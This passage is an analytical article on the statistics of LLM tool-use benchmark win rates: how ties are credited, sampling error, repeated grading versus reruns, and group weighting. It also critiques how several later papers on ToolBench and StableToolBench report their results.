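| Win rate, ties as half a win (%) | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Win rate, ties as losses (%) | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Win rate, ties dropped (%) | 64.3 | 56.5 |

A is ahead under two of the rules and behind under the third. Counting ties as losses also makes A look worse than the baseline, although it won 45 times and lost 25. Under that rule, an agent exactly as good as the baseline would score 35% if 30% of its comparisons were ties, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that an agent lost more often than it won.

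Dropping ties keeps 50% as the mark of equality but can exaggerate a small lead. An agent with two wins, one loss and 97 ties would have a win rate of 67%. Counting each tie as half a win would put it at 50.5%, which more fairly describes two agents that the judge could hardly tell apart. This rule, which ToolEval also used, seems the best default. But any of the three rules is acceptable if the report also gives the numbers of wins, losses and ties, since readers can then apply another rule.

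### How much a win rate varies by chance

If there are no ties and an agent wins a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true win rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. Near 50%, the formula gives these values:

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 61, StableToolBench's smallest group | 6.4 | ±12.5 |
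| 200, a typical ToolBench group | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 765, all of StableToolBench | 1.8 | ±3.5 |

With ties as half-wins, the error is somewhat smaller, because a tie is never more than half a point from the average.

The uncertainty in the gap between two agents depends on how far their wins overlap. Let $b$ be the share of tasks on which only the first agent beats the baseline, and $c$ the share on which only the second does. Then

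$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If the agents with win rates of 70% (A) and 65% (B) were instead compared on 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap would depend on how much their wins overlapped. If their wins were unrelated, it would be 4.7 points, and a five-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better. If B won only on tasks that A also won, it would be 1.5 points, and the lead would be convincing. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so readers need the verdict on each task to know which case applies.

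Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many tasks a benchmark needs to find the better of two agents 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false result when the agents are equal. If one agent does better on 55% of the informative tasks, the benchmark needs 617 informative tasks, which means 1,012 tasks in total with their most informative baseline and 1,372 with o3. Both totals are more than StableToolBench has. If one agent does better on 70% of the informative tasks, a total of 61 tasks is enough with the most informative baseline. StableToolBench's smallest group has 61 tasks, so on its own it can reliably detect only very large differences. The proportion of tasks that are informative may be different for tool use.

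### Grading the same run three times

The error bars that Guo and colleagues give for StableToolBench are much smaller than these figures because they cover only repeated grading of a single run. GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct, for example, has a pass rate of 52.5 ± 0.0 on the 61 tasks of the smallest group. The zero means the judge gave the same total each time, but the sampling error is still about six points by the formula above.

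Suppose the agent in the Lyon example happens to choose a museum directory that is missing Lyon. The judge can grade that path a hundred times and fail it every time, but in a second run the agent might choose the other directory and succeed. Evaluators can only see this variation by running the agent again.

Extra grading does remove some noise, but usually not much. If scores vary by 3 points between runs and by 1.5 points between gradings of one run, the total variation with $m$ gradings is

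$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{1.5^2}{m}}$$

This is 3.4 points with one grading and 3.1 with three, and no number of gradings can bring it below 3.

A win rate also depends on the baseline's run. If GPT-3.5 Turbo did unusually well by chance when Guo and colleagues ran it, every agent's win rate would be too low. The ranking might not change, because all the agents were compared with the same baseline paths, but another group that ran the baseline again would get different win rates. The 2024 re-run of ToolBench gives an idea of how large the difference could be, since two new runs of one agent scored 46.5% and 53.0% against its first run.

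### Averaging the groups

StableToolBench's headline scores are unweighted averages of six group scores, so the smallest group counts for 17% of the score with only 8% of the tasks. This raises the standard error slightly, from about 1.8 points to 1.9, but it can affect close comparisons more.

By this average, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 71.3% with ReAct and 70.2% with DFS. Multiplying each group's percentage by its number of tasks gives the actual wins:

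| Group | Tasks | Wins with ReAct | Wins with DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | 163 | 116 | 119 |
| I1-Cat. | 153 | 118 | 115 |
| I1-Tool | 158 | 97 | 108 |
| I2-Inst. | 106 | 84 | 82 |
| I2-Cat. | 124 | 89 | 83 |
| I3-Inst. | 61 | 41 | 37 |
| Total | 765 | 545 | 544 |

ReAct won one more task than DFS. Most of its apparent 1.1-point lead comes from the extra weight of the I3 group, where it won four more.

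The groups partly reflect what ToolLLaMA saw in training, so for other agents a single total over all the tasks, with the groups listed separately, is easier to interpret than a score that weights the groups equally. Equal weights would be reasonable if each group tested a separate skill that mattered equally.

### What recent papers report

Four later papers use ToolBench's tasks or StableToolBench's selection from them. The table compares their methods with those behind StableToolBench's published scores.

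| System tested | Backend | Judge | Baseline | Credit for a tie | Error bars on win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench's agents (2024) | Cache, live APIs and simulator | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) with ReAct | Unspecified; scores fit whole wins | None |
| ToolPlanner (2024) | Unspecified | ChatGPT | ToolBench's reference answers | Unspecified | None |
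| MIRROR (2025) | StableToolBench's | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | GPT-3.5 with ReAct | None | None |
| OPT-350M (2025) | No live APIs; otherwise unspecified | ChatGPT | Unspecified | Unspecified | No win rates published |
| ToolGate (2026) | Unspecified | Unnamed language models | Qwen-3 235B with ReAct | Unspecified | None |

*MIRROR* comes closest to StableToolBench, with the same backend and judge version, but its baseline may be different. It tested the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and left the win rate blank for that model with ReAct, so this run was probably the baseline. The run passed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for the June 2023 version in StableToolBench. The different baseline alone could account for a difference of a few points between the two papers' win rates.

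Comparisons within *MIRROR* are safer. With GPT-4o, the new agent had a win rate of 85.4%, ahead of 78.4% for the next best, an earlier multi-agent system called Smurfs. If the agents' wins were unrelated, the standard error of that gap is about two points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. The 0.3-point gap between Smurfs and Reflexion, another method that has an agent review its own attempts, could be chance. The paper gives margins for its pass rates, but it reports one rate as 54.9 ± 0.0 on 163 tasks, where sampling error alone is almost four points.

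*ToolPlanner* uses ToolBench's reference answers as its baseline, and these don't vary from run to run as a rerun agent's answers would. A table by Wu and colleagues lists ToolPlanner's 75% next to StableToolBench's win rates on I3 tasks, including 60.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with DFS. But the two sets of figures have different baselines, judges and numbers of tasks (100 for ToolPlanner and 61 for StableToolBench). Such differences can change a win rate considerably. ToolLLaMA's second version won 69% in the test by Wu and colleagues, but the figures they took from StableToolBench are 24.6% with ReAct and 50.8% with DFS.

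In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that checks specified conditions before and after each tool call. They write that, with GPT-5.2, it beat its strongest rival by about 4–6% in win rate, but the scores in their results differ by only 2.2 to 3.5 points. They don't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate the standard errors. If the I3 group had ToolBench's original 100 requests, ToolGate's score of 95.3% there would have a standard error of about two points, and its lead of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. Tool-Planner, another system in the results, is unrelated to ToolPlanner.

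ToolGate's scores can't be compared directly with MIRROR's, because ToolGate's baseline, Qwen-3 235B, is much newer than MIRROR's, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Running on Qwen-3 235B, ToolGate had a win rate of 65.5% against its baseline on single-tool tasks. If the Qwen baseline beat the GPT-3.5 one 70% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that ToolGate beats GPT-3.5 about 82% of the time, close to MIRROR's scores. Neither paper compares the two baselines. Even with a measured figure, the calculation would need the same tasks, backend and judge throughout.

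In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) trained OPT-350M, a 2022 model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on ToolBench's solution paths. They report a pass rate of 77.55% on all 1,100 test requests, against 30.18% for ToolLLaMA with DFS and 26.00% for ChatGPT with ReAct. Qin and colleagues had published pass rates of 66.7% and 40.2% for the same two agents.

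According to Jhandi and colleagues, the judge assessed the paths "without requiring live API execution". This might only mean that the judge graded the paths after the agents had finished, as always happens in ToolEval, or it might mean that the agents' calls never reached a service. The paper doesn't mention a cache or a simulator, and without any backend an agent would get no tool responses. It could then pass only by making up an answer that looked complete. Until the source of the responses is clear, the 77.55% can't support the paper's conclusion that a small model uses tools better than much larger ones.

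With 1,100 tasks, the sampling error is only about 1.3 points, far too small to explain a 47-point lead. The paper mentions an analysis of confidence intervals but doesn't report them, and it describes ToolEval's win rate without giving one. It counts every task equally. Averaging the six groups instead would have lowered ChatGPT's score from 26.0% to 24.3%, because ChatGPT passed only 5% of the I3 requests.

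### What a reproducible win rate requires

Another research group should be able to grade the saved paths again, or run the agents again, and know how close its result ought to be. For that, a report has to give:

- the list of tasks, the number in each group and the weight of each group in the average;
- the backend, including the version of any simulator, the copy of the cache and the dates of any live calls;
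- the exact model version, method and settings for each agent and for the baseline, along with the baseline's saved solution paths;
- the judge's version and prompt, the number of votes per pair and the order in which it saw the paths;
- any rule that decides a pair without a direct comparison, such as an automatic win for a path that passed;
- the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and the credit for a tie;
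- the number of separate runs, and whether the error bars cover new runs, new tasks or only repeated grading.

A file with the verdict on every task would be the most useful addition. Readers could then change the tie rule or the weights, and calculate the error in the gap between two agents from the tasks where their verdicts differed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues released about 900,000 verdicts from their experiments, enough to rebuild the rankings with a different baseline.
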